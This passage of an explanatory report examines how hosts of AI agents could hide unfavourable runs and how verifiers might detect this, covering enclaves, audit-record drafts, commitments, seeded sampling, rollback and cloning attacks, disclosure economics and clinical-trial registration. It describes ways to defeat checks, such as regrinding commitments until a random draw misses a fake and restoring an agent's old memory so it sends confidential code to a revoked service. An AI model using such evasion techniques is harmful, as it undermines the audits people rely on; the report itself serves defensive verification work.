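The enclave also created the private key for a cryptocurrency wallet and never released it. If only a trading agent can sign the wallet's transactions, the wallet's public history includes every trade the agent made through it, and the host cannot add or remove trades.

The host could still suppress posts. Nous Research itself says the developers could "pull the power plug" on the machine. A host also controls the enclave's internet connection, and Kaptchuk and colleagues list censoring an enclave's messages among a malicious host's basic powers.

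Suppressing particular posts would have been harder. The developers could not see inside the enclave, and its connection to X would normally have hidden each post from them until it was published. They could have silenced the agent at a convenient time, such as after bad news it was likely to comment on, but they would have been guessing what it was about to write. The agent was scheduled to post every 30 minutes, or 48 times a day, so a follower could have counted the missing posts but could not have told a deliberate shutdown from a fault.

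TEE_HEE reached its model through a service called OpenRouter, which was a weak point. Nous Research states that the design relied on OpenRouter to run its requests faithfully. If OpenRouter had been dishonest, it could have read each reply before the agent posted it and substituted a different one.

The arrangement was also temporary. Seven days after launch, the enclave released the passwords so that the developers could recover the account or hand it to another agent. After that, the developers could have deleted old posts or written new ones. A follower who wanted the full record would have needed to copy the posts during the first week.

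### What draft standards say about completeness

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, has received several proposals for agent audit records. They are individual drafts with no official standing, and as of November 2026 the IETF had not formed a working group on the subject.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) covers this question in the most detail. The August version requires high-risk systems to write a record before an agent moves money, changes anything outside the system or delegates a task. It also says each session should end with a closing record that gives the number of entries. If an agent crashes first, monitoring software should notice the unfinished session and add a closing record that marks the session as failed.

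These rules make it harder to cut a session short unnoticed, but they do not stop a host from withholding whole sessions.

Sharif also recommends that, in more trusted systems, a component independent of the agent write the records, because it "has no incentive to omit or alter records". That is reasonable if the danger is a misbehaving agent, but not if it is the host. The draft counts a gateway or a helper process as independent, and the host may run both. A host that wants to hide a run has an incentive to omit records, whichever program writes them.

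*No Decision Without a Record* reports that the November version adds signed completeness statements. A signature would show who claimed that a record was complete, and a withheld output that later surfaced could prove the claim false, but the signature would not help anyone find that output. Another draft the study cites concedes that checking the records can never show whether some relevant actions went unrecorded.

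Some drafts address the host's role more directly. The IETF's *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT*, from April 2026, separates the agent's operator, who signs the records, from an independent "Evidence Custodian", who registers them. The custodian's registration rules include a check for gaps in the sequence. This stops an operator from removing a submitted record unnoticed, but the operator still decides what to submit. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* has several parties generate records of the same chain of events so that an auditor can compare them, though it makes attestation optional.

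*Decision Records* (Bradley B., 2026) points out that most audit software writes a record only when an action happens, so if an agent receives permission to do something and never does it, there is no record. If the software records the decision itself, an auditor can see trades that the host approved and then dropped, as well as those it carried out.

### Checking a record without publishing it

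A complete record would reveal a trading agent's strategy or a medical agent's patients, but the host can keep the contents private and still let others check them. Under *HANSARD*, each organisation publishes only the Merkle roots of its log and discloses entries when the law requires it, with proofs that the roots cover those entries. The roots take up little space, so an organisation can keep them for years after deleting the contents.

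Publishing a plain hash of each entry is riskier. Sharif's draft replaces the details of a tool call with their hash, on the grounds that nobody can reverse it. But if an agent can only buy or sell one of ten currencies in a fixed amount, an outsider can hash all twenty possible orders and see which one matches. A commitment prevents this by including a long random number $r$ that the host keeps secret:

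$$C=H(r\,\|\,e)$$

where $e$ is the entry and $H$ is the hash function.

The host should also publish the number of entries. A verifier can compare it with the number of trades at the exchange without learning anything about the individual trades. As in the earlier example, the totals can still match if one trade is missing and another is invented, so the count is only a first check.

Another kind of commitment lets the host prove a total. If trade $i$ made a profit of $x_i$ dollars, the host publishes

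$$C_i=g^{x_i}h^{r_i}$$

where $g$ and $h$ are fixed public values in a suitable mathematical group and $r_i$ is again random and secret. Multiplying the commitments adds up the profits:

$$\prod_i C_i=g^{\sum x_i}\,h^{\sum r_i}$$

The host reveals the two sums, and the verifier checks that they fit the product of all the published commitments. If three trades made 40 dollars, lost 70 and made 20, the host can prove a total loss of 10 dollars without revealing any single result. If it left out the losing trade and claimed a profit of 60 dollars, the check would fail.

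More general zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true while revealing nothing else, can cover other measures. For example, the host could prove that at least 60% of the committed trades made money without giving the exact share. None of these proofs shows that the committed numbers are true or that the host committed to every trade. A host that never commits to the losing trade can prove a profit of 60 dollars on the other two.

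Random sampling can address both problems if the verifier has an independent record:

1. The host publishes the root of its log and the number of entries for the period.
2. The verifier then picks random events from the independent record, using a randomness beacon so that neither side can influence the choice.
3. For each event, the host proves that its log contains a matching entry and shows that entry to the verifier alone.

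The order matters, because a host that knew the sample in advance could add just those entries before publishing the root. If a share $f$ of the events is missing from the host's log, the chance that a sample of $n$ events includes at least one of them is, by the earlier formula for favourable results,

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

If 5% of the events are missing, 59 samples give a 95% chance of finding a gap. This assumes the draws are independent. If the verifier never picks the same event twice from a record of 1,000, the chance is slightly higher, at 95.6%.

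| Share of events missing | Samples needed for a 95% chance of finding a gap |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The calculation works only if the verifier samples from the independent record. A sample from the host's own log contains only events the host logged, so it can't reveal omissions, however large it is. It can still reveal false entries if the verifier checks each sampled entry against the exchange's records.

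Sampling finds widespread omissions easily but often misses rare ones. If a host has left out one of 1,000 trades, the verifier has to check 950 to have a 95% chance of finding it. When a few trades matter much more than the rest, the verifier can choose each trade with probability proportional to its value. Suppose the host has hidden ten of 1,000 trades, and those ten make up 20% of the money traded. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, the verifier would need about 300 checks with ordinary sampling but only 14 when sampling by value.

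## How can secret re-runs and copies be ruled out?

Independent records don't cover runs of an agent that the host has copied to an unmonitored machine. The host can run the copy fifty times and publish one result, and the proof for that result would look the same as if the copy had run only once.

Cryptographers have looked for ways to make a second run impossible. A less demanding approach lets the host run the agent any number of times but ensures that every run gives the same answer. Where neither works, a verifier may still be able to limit the number of runs.

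### Programs that run only once

*One-Time Programs* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2008) proposed a program that a user can run only once, on an input of their choice. Ordinary software cannot have this property because, as Matthew Green explains in a 2022 blog post of the same name, a user can wipe the computer, reinstall the original file and run it again with no trace of the earlier run.

Goldwasser and colleagues therefore add a small physical device, the one-time memory. It stores two secret keys, gives the user whichever one they ask for and refuses all further requests. A one-time program uses one of these memories for each bit of the input:

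1. The issuer translates the program into a circuit of simple logic gates and assigns two random keys to every wire, one for the value 0 and one for the value 1.
2. The issuer encrypts each gate so that a person with one key for each incoming wire can recover only one key for the outgoing wire.
3. For each bit of the input, the issuer stores the two possible keys in a one-time memory and sends the memories to the user with the encrypted circuit.
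4. The user chooses an input, collects one key per bit and works through the circuit to the output.

To try a second input, the user would need keys that the memories no longer give out. The same method can allow a fixed number of runs instead of one.

Goldwasser and colleagues considered putting the whole program on a sealed processor with a counter, but rejected it because a complex chip has more ways to leak its secrets. A one-time memory has to protect only the keys it has never read, plus a single tamper-proof bit that marks it as used. But Green wrote in 2022 that, to his knowledge, nobody had built one-time memories for real use.

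Green's team tried to imitate them with hardware that phones already contain. A phone's security chip can erase a stored key after too many wrong passcodes. The issuer puts one key in a store behind passcode 0 and another in a store behind passcode 1, shuffles the two stores, and allows one guess at each. An honest user tries the same digit on both and gets one key. But a cheat whose first guess succeeds, which happens half the time, can switch digits and get the second key as well. Using more than two stores per bit lowers the chance that this cheating works.

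For an AI agent, the circuit is a bigger obstacle than the hardware. *Comparison of Fully Homomorphic Encryption and Garbled Circuit Techniques* (2025) measured 3.54 MiB of circuit data for a two-layer neural network. The issuer has to build and send a fresh circuit for every use. By a rough estimate, an eight-bit multiplication takes about a hundred encrypted gates of 32 bytes each, so a language model with 8 billion parameters would need about 25 terabytes of circuit data for every token.

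Quantum states could replace the devices, because no general method can copy an unknown quantum state, as *Quantum One-Time Programs, Revisited* (2024) explains. *Quantum One-Time Protection of any Randomized Algorithm* (Gunn and Movassagh, 2024) combines a quantum token with an obfuscated program, which users can run but not read. The program accepts an input only if the user has authenticated it with the token, and authenticating an input uses up the token. The scheme covers generative AI models, and a larger model does not need a larger token. However, the obfuscated program must contain the entire model, and the security proof treats the obfuscation as a perfect black box.

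*Query-Limited RAM Programs and their Applications* (Liu, Raizes and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to programs that keep a memory between steps. The user cannot rewind such a program or split it into two histories. In one version, the user can later prove an upper limit on how much they have used the program, which is close to what an investor would want from a trading agent's host. The scheme depends on quantum tokens and equally idealised scrambling. Somebody other than the host would also have to prepare the program, because the host could otherwise prepare a second copy.

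### Fixing the seed after everything else

The model's software uses random numbers to help pick each token, and it generates them from a starting value called a seed. In Sable, the client's nonce is the seed, so repeating a prompt gives the same answer. If the host is also the client, a randomness beacon can supply the seed, provided the host has already committed to everything else.

Suppose that a trading agent makes one decision a day, at noon:

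1. Before the record begins, the host registers the agent's identity $A$, which covers its model, prompts and data sources.
2. At 11:58, the host collects the day's prices $x$, with proofs of where they came from. It publishes the commitment $C=H(r\,\|\,A\,\|\,x\,\|\,t)$, where $r$ is a secret random number and $t$ is the deadline for reporting.
3. At noon, the beacon issues its value $B$.
4. The host computes the seed $s=H(B\,\|\,C)$ and runs the agent with it.
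5. By the deadline, 12:10, the host publishes the decision, its output proof and the values behind $C$.

If the agent calls the model several times, each call can use its own seed, such as $H(s\,\|\,1)$ and $H(s\,\|\,2)$. The verifier checks that the commitment came before noon and that the decision matches the seed.

Suppose the agent recommends buying 40% of the time at these prices, and the host wants to buy. If the host can re-run the agent freely, it has an 87% chance of getting at least one recommendation to buy in four runs, and a 99% chance in nine. With the beacon's seed, its chance stays at 40% however many times it repeats the run.

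The seed fixes only the model's randomness. If the agent looked up prices during the run, the host could repeat the lookup a few seconds later and get a different transcript, so the commitment should include the prices. This is harder when the agent decides during the run what to search for. It would then need a frozen copy of its sources, or an independent witness that records the first answer to every search.

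### Why the commitment has to come first

A host can defeat the scheme if the random choice depends only on values that it controls. *Seal, Then Sample* measured how quickly this can happen in a different setting, where the host commits to intermediate values of a model's computation and a random draw decides which sections it must prove. If anyone can calculate the draw from the commitment alone, a dishonest host can fake a value, commit to it, check which sections were drawn, and start again if they would expose the fake.

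For the small model GPT-2, each attempt took about 12.5 milliseconds on a laptop. The draw covered 25 sections, and one faked value spoiled two of them. Even if the draw selected 20 of the 25, both bad sections would escape with probability

$$\frac{5}{25}\times\frac{4}{24}=\frac{1}{30}$$

so the host would need about 30 attempts, or less than half a second. The host of a trading agent could cheat in the same way if the seed were simply a hash of $C$. It would change $r$ and run the agent again until a seed led to a purchase.

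An outside beacon stops this only under conditions that *Seal, Then Sample* sets out. A service must accept exactly one commitment for each session before the beacon's value exists. The rules must name the beacon round in advance so that the host can't pick a favorable one. A retry after a crash must not produce a new draw. If the host in the trading example could register ten commitments before noon and open whichever it liked, it would have ten seeds and a 99.4% chance of at least one recommendation to buy.

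Somebody has to run the service that enforces these rules. The software behind *Seal, Then Sample* accepts a beacon's value but does not include that service, and the main performance tests ran without a beacon.

### Checking a run against its seed

A verifier can't always confirm the seed by repeating the run and comparing the text. Computers round off numbers, and the rounding depends on the order of the arithmetic, which changes with the hardware and with how many requests a server is handling. *DiFR* cites an experiment in which a large Qwen model, given the same input 1,000 times, produced 80 different outputs even though the software always chose the likeliest token. A host can therefore still choose among different outputs when random sampling is turned off.

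*DiFR* tests whether an output is close enough to what the seed should have produced. The model gives every possible next token $i$ a score $\ell_i$. A common sampling method adds random noise $g_i$, generated from the seed, and picks the token with the highest total

$$z_i=\ell_i+T g_i$$

where $T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how varied the output is. The verifier computes these totals from the same seed. If $\hat t$ is the verifier's top token and $t^*$ is the one in the host's output, the divergence is

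$$\delta=z_{\hat t}-z_{t^*}$$

The value is zero when the tokens match and small when rounding has changed which of two nearly tied tokens was chosen. It is usually larger for a token that the seed would not have produced. The verifier caps extreme values and averages over many tokens. This takes one pass over the finished text, which uses less compute than generating it again, and the host does no extra work.

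The researchers tested three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters on 2,000 prompts. Over 98% of tokens matched between an honest host and the verifier. The wrong-seed test is the most relevant to selective disclosure, because a host that re-runs its agent and passes off a later result has used the wrong seed. For the two smaller models, the method reliably detected a wrong seed within 100 to 500 tokens, even when the honest runs came from several kinds of hardware. For the largest model, detection took a few thousand tokens when the hardware varied.

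A trading decision may be shorter than that. The verifier can test many decisions together, but the result then applies only to the batch as a whole, so a host that cheated on one day in fifty might pass. A host may also need to change only one important word. The closest experiment to this simulated a fault that chose 1% of tokens at random from the two most likely options. On the largest model with mixed hardware, the standard score could not reliably distinguish this fault from the rounding differences of an honest host. A score that gave more weight to rare, large divergences worked much better, as did matching the verifier's hardware to the host's.

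Rounding differences also give the host a little choice over the reply. If rounding could legitimately change 2% of tokens, a 300-token reply would have about six such tokens, and two options for each would allow 64 different replies. Most would probably lead to the same recommendation, but a host could search for one that did not. Software that always does the arithmetic in the same order would remove this choice, provided that the host and the verifier use the same hardware and program.

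To use *DiFR*, the verifier needs the model's parameters and the exact sampling procedure, and the service has to let users set the seed. Outsiders therefore cannot use it to check VeriTrade, whose model runs privately at Anthropic, although Anthropic could check its own service. *DiFR* also does not include tests of speculative decoding, a common technique in which a smaller model drafts text for a larger one. The paper's second method compares the model's internal values and can detect a compressed model from two tokens, but it does not check the sampling, so it would accept an output from any seed.

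### What the host can still choose

The host can test different prompts before it commits to one. It might find that one wording leads to a purchase 40% of the time and another 70% of the time, and register the second. The beacon prevents the host from choosing the draw, but the host can still choose a prompt that makes the outcome it wants more likely. Fixing the prompt for a whole year, with only the prices changing, gives the host much less opportunity to do this.

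The host can also withhold a decision, since it sees the result shortly after noon and has until 12:10 to publish it. If it publishes only recommendations to buy, about 12 decisions will appear in a 30-day month. But anyone can count the other 18 or so commitments that have no result, so the verifier knows how many runs were due and can allow for the missing ones.

### Restarting or copying a TEE

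A TEE's hardware can attest to the program it ran. *One-Time Programs made Practical* (2019) uses a TEE to limit a program to one run. The protected program stores a marker that only it can reach, and after one run it refuses to run again. However, a TEE's owner controls the power supply and the disk, and can use them to make a program repeat itself.

*The Forking Way* (2024) describes the two main methods. A protected program usually saves its state to disk in encrypted form so that it can recover from a crash. Suppose that it starts in state $s_0$ and receives two inputs, $i_1$ and $i_2$. It should move through

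$$s_1=f(s_0,i_1),\qquad s_2=f(s_1,i_2)$$

If the owner stops the program after the first input and restarts it with the old file, the program goes from $s_0$ to $f(s_0,i_2)$ and keeps no memory of $i_1$. This is called a rollback. The owner can also start a second copy of the program on the same machine, which is called cloning.

Re-runs and copies both give the host of a trading agent another chance to get a different answer. If the agent recommends selling, the host can restore the state it saved that morning and ask again, or start ten copies and ask each the same question, and every answer will carry a valid attestation.

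Cloning gets less attention from designers than rollback. *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (Briongos, Karame and colleagues, 2026) examined 72 applications for SGX, Intel's older type of TEE. SGX does not limit how many copies of a program an owner can start on a machine, and it cannot tell them apart. Cloning worked against 14 of the applications, including three that were protected against rollback.

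None of the seven machine-learning applications was among the 14, but Briongos and colleagues counted an attack only if it exploited the program's stored state. A host that wants more outputs to choose from benefits from a second copy even if the program stores nothing.

The team had earlier built CloneBuster, a detector that lets a protected program look for copies of itself by measuring how quickly it can reach data in the processor's cache. Copies push each other's data out of the cache, which slows access. In tests, the detector was almost perfectly accurate, but it can't find a copy on a different machine.

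### Counters and ledgers

A trusted counter can prevent rollback. Each time the program saves its state, it raises a counter in protected hardware and stores the new value with the state. After a restart, it compares the stored value with the counter and rejects an old saved state.

*Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) notes that a crash at the wrong moment looks the same as an attack. Some systems recover by repeating the interrupted step, but this is safe only if the step always gives the same output. An agent with a fixed seed and fixed inputs nearly meets that condition, whereas an ordinary agent would sample a new output after every crash.

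Hardware counters are also slow and hard to obtain. *A Last-Level Defense for Application Integrity and Confidentiality* (2023) gives a limit of 20 increments a second, which is enough for a trading agent but not for a busy service. According to Briongos and colleagues, SGX has no hardware counters in the cloud.

Other designs keep the counter or the history on several machines. In *ROTE* (2017), a group of machines keep track of one another's state, and an attacker has to reset all of them to succeed. *Nimble*, by Angel, Basu and colleagues, uses a ledger that several TEEs maintain together, so a program can check whether the data it loaded is the latest version. A shared ledger can also limit clones. If two copies try to add the next entry to the same history, the ledger accepts only one. Each copy must keep its output hidden until the ledger accepts its entry, as in the ledger-bound enclaves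 of Kaptchuk and colleagues. Otherwise, the host could read both answers and submit the one it preferred.

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to agents. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* warns that a host can use rollback to split an agent's memory into conflicting versions. Forough and colleagues list rollback resistance among the properties that a TEE does not provide on its own.

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ElephantAgent*, built a defence for a coding agent. Before each cycle of planning and action, protected software hashes the agent's memory and the descriptions of its tools. The software compares the result with the latest entry in a ledger that several TEEs maintain away from the host's machine, and stops the agent if the two differ.

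In one test, an organisation had withdrawn its approval of an outside code-review service, and an attacker restored an older memory in which the approval still stood. The unprotected agent sent confidential code to that service in all ten trials. Five other defences failed in seven to ten of the ten trials, because the restored memory was genuine and contained nothing suspicious. ElephantAgent blocked every attempt and added 2% to 7% to the running time, excluding variation in the model's own speed.

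ElephantAgent protects an honest user against an attacker on the host's machine. It relies on the user to approve the agent's starting state, but the host of a trading agent may also be its user, and could then approve a fresh start at any time. ElephantAgent's definition of a continuous history also excludes cycles that never finish, so it does not guarantee a count of abandoned attempts.

### Limits on the number of runs

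Even if nobody can rule out extra runs, a verifier can look for an upper limit on $N$, the number of runs the host made. One approach is to accept results only from a single registered instance. A registry records the agent's identity and gives one copy at a time short-lived permission to add results to the record. Other copies can still run, but verifiers ignore their outputs.

This assumes that the registry is honest, that the host can't extract the registered copy's key, and that it can't easily register again under another name. It also doesn't prevent rehearsals, because once the beacon issues its value, the host can run an unregistered copy with the same seed and learn what the registered one will recommend. The registry therefore has to treat a result as due at every scheduled time, whether or not the registered copy ran.

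A deposit can make the host pay for each missing result. Suppose an independent party holds the host's money and keeps $1,000 whenever a result misses its deadline. A host willing to lose $10,000 can then hide at most ten results. If each registered copy needs its own $1,000 deposit, a host that wants 1,024 copies has to set aside $1,024,000, though it gets the money back if every result appears on time.

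The deposit-holder needs a schedule of the results due. It also has to keep the deposit after a genuine crash, because otherwise any host could withhold a result and blame a crash. With a $1,000 deposit, a reliable host whose machine fails once in a hundred runs would lose an average of $10 per run.

The company that runs the model can provide an upper limit on the number of runs without any new equipment, because it knows how many calls an account has made. In the earlier example of a host that shows twenty passes on a safety check, if each complete run takes four model calls, the twenty runs account for 80 calls. If the company counted 88, the other eight could be two more complete runs, or eight runs that the host stopped after the first call. A verifier who began with even odds that the agent is safe would now put them at about 640 to 1 if there were 22 runs in total, or about 7 to 1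 if there were 28.

A count of complete runs is therefore much more useful than a count of calls, but the model company may not know where one run ends and the next begins. The company must also report the count honestly, and the count doesn't include calls from another account or to a model that the host runs itself.

If a verifier has no other way to limit the number of runs, it can rely on their cost, but this rarely helps with a language model. *DiFR* puts the price of generating text at a few dollars per million tokens. At $3 per million, a run of 10,000 tokens costs three cents, so an unsafe agent could collect its twenty passes for about a dollar. When a run needs a laboratory or real trades, cost is a limit only if the host can't get the same result from a cheap simulation.

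## Can incentives and reporting rules make hosts disclose unfavourable runs?

A host can usually make extra runs in secret, so a verifier often depends on the host to disclose the bad ones. Economists have studied when people voluntarily disclose unfavourable information, and medicine has had rules requiring it for decades.

### When silence counts as bad news

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued in 1981 that sellers may voluntarily disclose unfavourable information because buyers will otherwise assume something worse. Suppose a host has measured its agent's success rate, which is equally likely to be 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%. The host can prove the true figure or stay silent, but can't fake a different one. Buyers pay more for an agent they expect to succeed more often.

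If every host stayed silent, buyers would expect the average, 60%. Hosts with 80% or 100% would therefore gain by disclosing. Once they do, buyers know that a silent host has 60% at most, and they expect 40%. The host with 60% then gains by disclosing, which lowers the expectation to 30%, so the host with 40% gains by disclosing too. Only the host with 20% has nothing to gain, and buyers correctly take its silence to mean 20%. Economists call this unravelling.

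Unravelling needs evidence that nobody can forge, which output proofs provide. It also requires buyers to know that the undisclosed result exists. Take the earlier host that shows twenty passes on a safety check, which a safe agent passes 99% of the time and an unsafe one 60%. If the model company confirms that there were exactly 22 complete runs, a verifier who began with even odds can assume that the two missing runs failed. The odds in favour of "safe" are then about 14 to 1. Showing one more pass would raise them to about 920 to 1, and showing two more would raise them to about 61,000 to 1. A host that has more passes will want to show them, so the verifier is right to assume that the missing runs failed. (The earlier figure of 640 to 1 assumed a host that shows twenty passes however many it has.)

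### Why a host can still stay silent

Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that unravelling stops early if the host might have no result to disclose. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, 75% of hosts have tested their agents, and the other 25% cannot prove that they haven't.

In equilibrium, hosts whose agents score below 33 stay silent. They make up a quarter of all hosts, and their agents average about 17. Another quarter of hosts never ran the test, and their agents would average 50. Buyers cannot tell the two groups apart, so they expect a silent host's agent to score about 33. A host whose agent scored 20 therefore does better by staying silent than by disclosing the score.

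If buyers believe that a host has a result with probability $q$, the score below which hosts stay silent is

$$t=100\times\frac{\sqrt{1-q}}{1+\sqrt{1-q}}$$

| Chance that the host has a result | Scores that hosts withhold |
|---|---|
| 50% | Below 41 |
| 75% | Below 33 |
| 90% | Below 24 |
| 99% | Below 9 |
| 100% | None |

The score below which a host withholds results falls slowly as buyers become more certain that a test took place. Even when buyers are 99% sure, the host still withholds the worst 9% of scores. A host that can test an agent privately in minutes can usually deny believably that it ran the test.

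Disclosure can also harm the host, for example by revealing a trading strategy to competitors. Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that such harm stops unravelling even when everybody knows that a result exists. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and disclosure is as bad for a host as losing $c$ points, hosts withhold every score below $2c$. For example, they withhold scores below 20 when disclosure is as bad as losing 10 points. Redaction and zero-knowledge proofs can encourage disclosure by reducing this harm to honest hosts.

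In both of these models, the host has at most one result. Mike Felgenhauer and Elisabeth Schulte's *Strategic Private Experimentation* (2014) considers someone who can run private experiments one after another and hide the failures. The audience sees only the successes and never learns how many experiments were run. Persuasion can still work if the experiments are accurate enough, because the audience can demand so many successes that faking them would cost too much.

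A simplified example shows how. Suppose that each run costs $c$ dollars, the host knows whether its agent is safe, and convincing the verifier is worth $V$ dollars. On average, $k$ passes cost a host with a safe agent $kc/0.99$ dollars and a host with an unsafe agent $kc/0.60$. The verifier can tell them apart by choosing a $k$ for which

$$\frac{kc}{0.99}<V<\frac{kc}{0.60}$$

If each run costs $1 and the host has $1,000 at stake, the verifier could require 700 passes. Getting them would cost the safe host about $707 and the unsafe host about $1,167, so only the safe host would find it worthwhile.

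The method fails when runs are cheap and the stakes are high. If a run costs three cents and $1 million is at stake, the verifier would have to demand more than 20 million passes. Felgenhauer and Schulte likewise find that persuasion becomes impossible at high stakes if the audience can look at only a limited number of results. The verifier also has to know how much a run costs the host and how much the host could gain.

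### Evidence that people trust silence too much

These models all assume that buyers draw the right conclusion from silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this assumption in a laboratory game. One player, the sender, saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and either disclosed it truthfully or said nothing. The other player, the receiver, guessed the number. Senders earned more when the guess was high, and receivers earned more when it was accurate.

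Senders disclosed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. If receivers had been as sceptical as the theory assumes, they would have taken silence to mean 1, and senders would have had no reason to hide a 2 or a 3. But many receivers were not sceptical enough, so senders gained by withholding unfavourable numbers. How much they withheld depended closely on how they expected receivers to react, and their expectations were accurate on average.

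Some trusting buyers are enough to change what hosts do. In the example with five success rates, suppose half of the buyers take silence to mean the overall average of 60%. If the hosts with rates of 20% and 40% stay silent, the other half correctly expect an average of 30%. Buyers then expect 45% on average from a silent host, which is more than either host's true rate, so both gain by staying silent.

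The film industry provides evidence from outside the laboratory. Distributors sometimes refuse to show a film to critics before it opens, and audiences ought to take this as a sign that the film is bad. Alexander Brown, Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo (2012), in *To Review or Not to Review?*, studied 1,303 films and estimated that withholding a film from critics raised its US box office revenue by 20% to 30%. Distributors choose which films to withhold, so the reliability of this estimate depends on how well the researchers controlled for quality.

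Jin, Luca and Martin found that people were not sceptical enough "in the absence of repeated feedback". This is discouraging for verifiers of AI agents. A cinema audience finds out whether a film was bad by watching it, but an investor may never learn about the runs that a host withheld and so gets few chances to become more sceptical. An article on VoxEU, a website about economic policy, recommends that policymakers help customers "to understand the sound of silence". For agents, that could mean a label stating how many runs were behind a result, or that the host has not disclosed the number.

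### What registration did for clinical trials

Another approach is to announce a test publicly before anyone knows its result. Drug companies have long had to tell the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about the trials they run to win approval for a drug, so the FDA's files gave researchers a nearly complete list of those trials to compare with the published results.

Erick Turner and colleagues made that comparison for 12 antidepressants in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008). The files contained 74 trials with 12,564 patients.

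| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published in line with that judgement | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | Not applicable | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Journals published 51 of the 74 trials, and 48 of those 51 (94%) appeared positive. The FDA judged 51% of the full set of 74 positive. The drugs' average effect also appeared 32% larger in the published trials than in the full set. All 12 drugs still beat placebo in the full set, so selection had exaggerated a real effect.

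The 11 trials that journals presented as positive were not withheld, but their reports emphasised a more flattering result than the one the researchers had planned to judge the drug by. A list of trials would not have revealed this without the original plans, which the FDA also had.

The US opened a public register, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000. From 2005, leading medical journals refused to publish trials that had not registered before enrolling patients. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later (8%).

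Kaplan and Irvin could not isolate the effect of registration, partly because standard heart treatment improved over those decades, which left less room for a new drug to help. But another of their findings suggests that selection played a part. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the main one. If researchers had been free to choose their main outcome after the trial, between 12 and 14 of the 25 (48% to 56%) could have looked successful, which is close to the rate before 2000.

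Registration works less well when nobody enforces it. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre (2020) checked 4,209 trials that US law required to post results within a year. Only 41% met the deadline, and only 64% had posted any results. The law allowed fines, but regulators had imposed none. Goldacre and colleagues (2019) compared 67 trials in five leading journals with their registered or published plans and found that only nine had reported their outcomes exactly as planned. Registration still made it possible to count these failures. Without it, the 36% of trials with no posted results would have been as hard to find as an agent's discarded runs.

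### What registration would require for agents

A register of agent evaluations would need an operator that the host doesn't control and a timestamp on every entry. Before the first run, the host would have to register:

- the identity of the agent, including its model, prompts and tools
- the tasks, or the method for drawing them
- the number of runs and the rule for stopping
- the measure of success, and how crashes and abandoned runs count towards it
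- the date by which the result is due

Each entry in the register would stay public until a result appeared beside it, even if the host abandoned the test. Readers could then see that a result was missing and treat that as bad news, because they would have much less reason to doubt that the test existed.

The biggest weakness of registration is that an agent's host can first run the whole evaluation fifty times on its own machines, then register it only if it expects to pass. A company can hardly run a trial on 5,000 heart patients in secret, because it needs hospitals, doctors and ethics committees. To prevent rehearsal from helping the host, someone else has to choose the tasks after registration. Even if the host has rehearsed on practice tasks, an agent that passes 60% of the time has only a 0.004% chance of passing twenty fresh tasks in a row. The host must also be unable to discard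 those twenty runs and try again, so the evaluator should run the agent itself or keep its own count of the runs.

A host could also register twenty tests and advertise one that it passed by luck. Readers could see the other nineteen in the register, unless the host had registered them under several subsidiaries. Each entry also has to be specific, because a host that registers "improved performance" as its measure can decide later what that means.

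A register of evaluations doesn't cover ordinary use. If a customer asks for advice and the host runs the agent ten times before replying, nobody would expect the host to register those runs as an evaluation.

Medical trial registration took hold because researchers wanted to publish in journals that refused unregistered trials. Buyers, insurers and the operators of public rankings could put similar pressure on hosts, but Chatbot Arena, one such ranking, does not make companies publish how many private variants they tried.

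### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act does not set up such a register, but it requires logs from "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job or loan applicants. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. An agent's host may be either or both.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system's operation. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and Article 26 puts the same duty on the deployer. None of the three articles requires the host to publish anything.

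According to Zhao and colleagues, amendments have postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027. The duties probably would not apply to a cryptocurrency trading agent such as VeriTrade, because trading is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

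Article 12 comes closest to requiring a full list of runs for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, which must log the start and end time of every use. Other systems must record "events relevant for" monitoring and the detection of risks, which leaves the provider to decide whether a retry or a discarded draft counts. The minimum retention period is six months, so an auditor who arrives in the eighth month may find that the host has lawfully deleted the log of a disputed run.

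The Act has stricter rules for tests than for everyday runs. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics they defined beforehand, and the technical documentation must include test logs and "all test reports", which, as written, covers unfavourable results too. But providers don't have to register tests before running them, so inspectors have no list against which to check for missing reports.

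National authorities can demand the documentation and logs, but customers and the public have no general right to see them. For most high-risk uses outside biometrics, the provider assesses its own compliance before selling the system, so an authority may not look at the logs until something has gone wrong.

### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind many agents. The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025 to help companies comply with these rules. The code's chapter on safety and security applies to the most capable models and addresses selection more directly than the Act does.

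Companies that sign this chapter send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model, with the results of their safety evaluations. For each relevant evaluation, the report must include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs. For an agent, a sample may be the trace of a whole run. The company must also include any runs that were important to its judgement of the risk, and supply more random samples if the AI Office asks.

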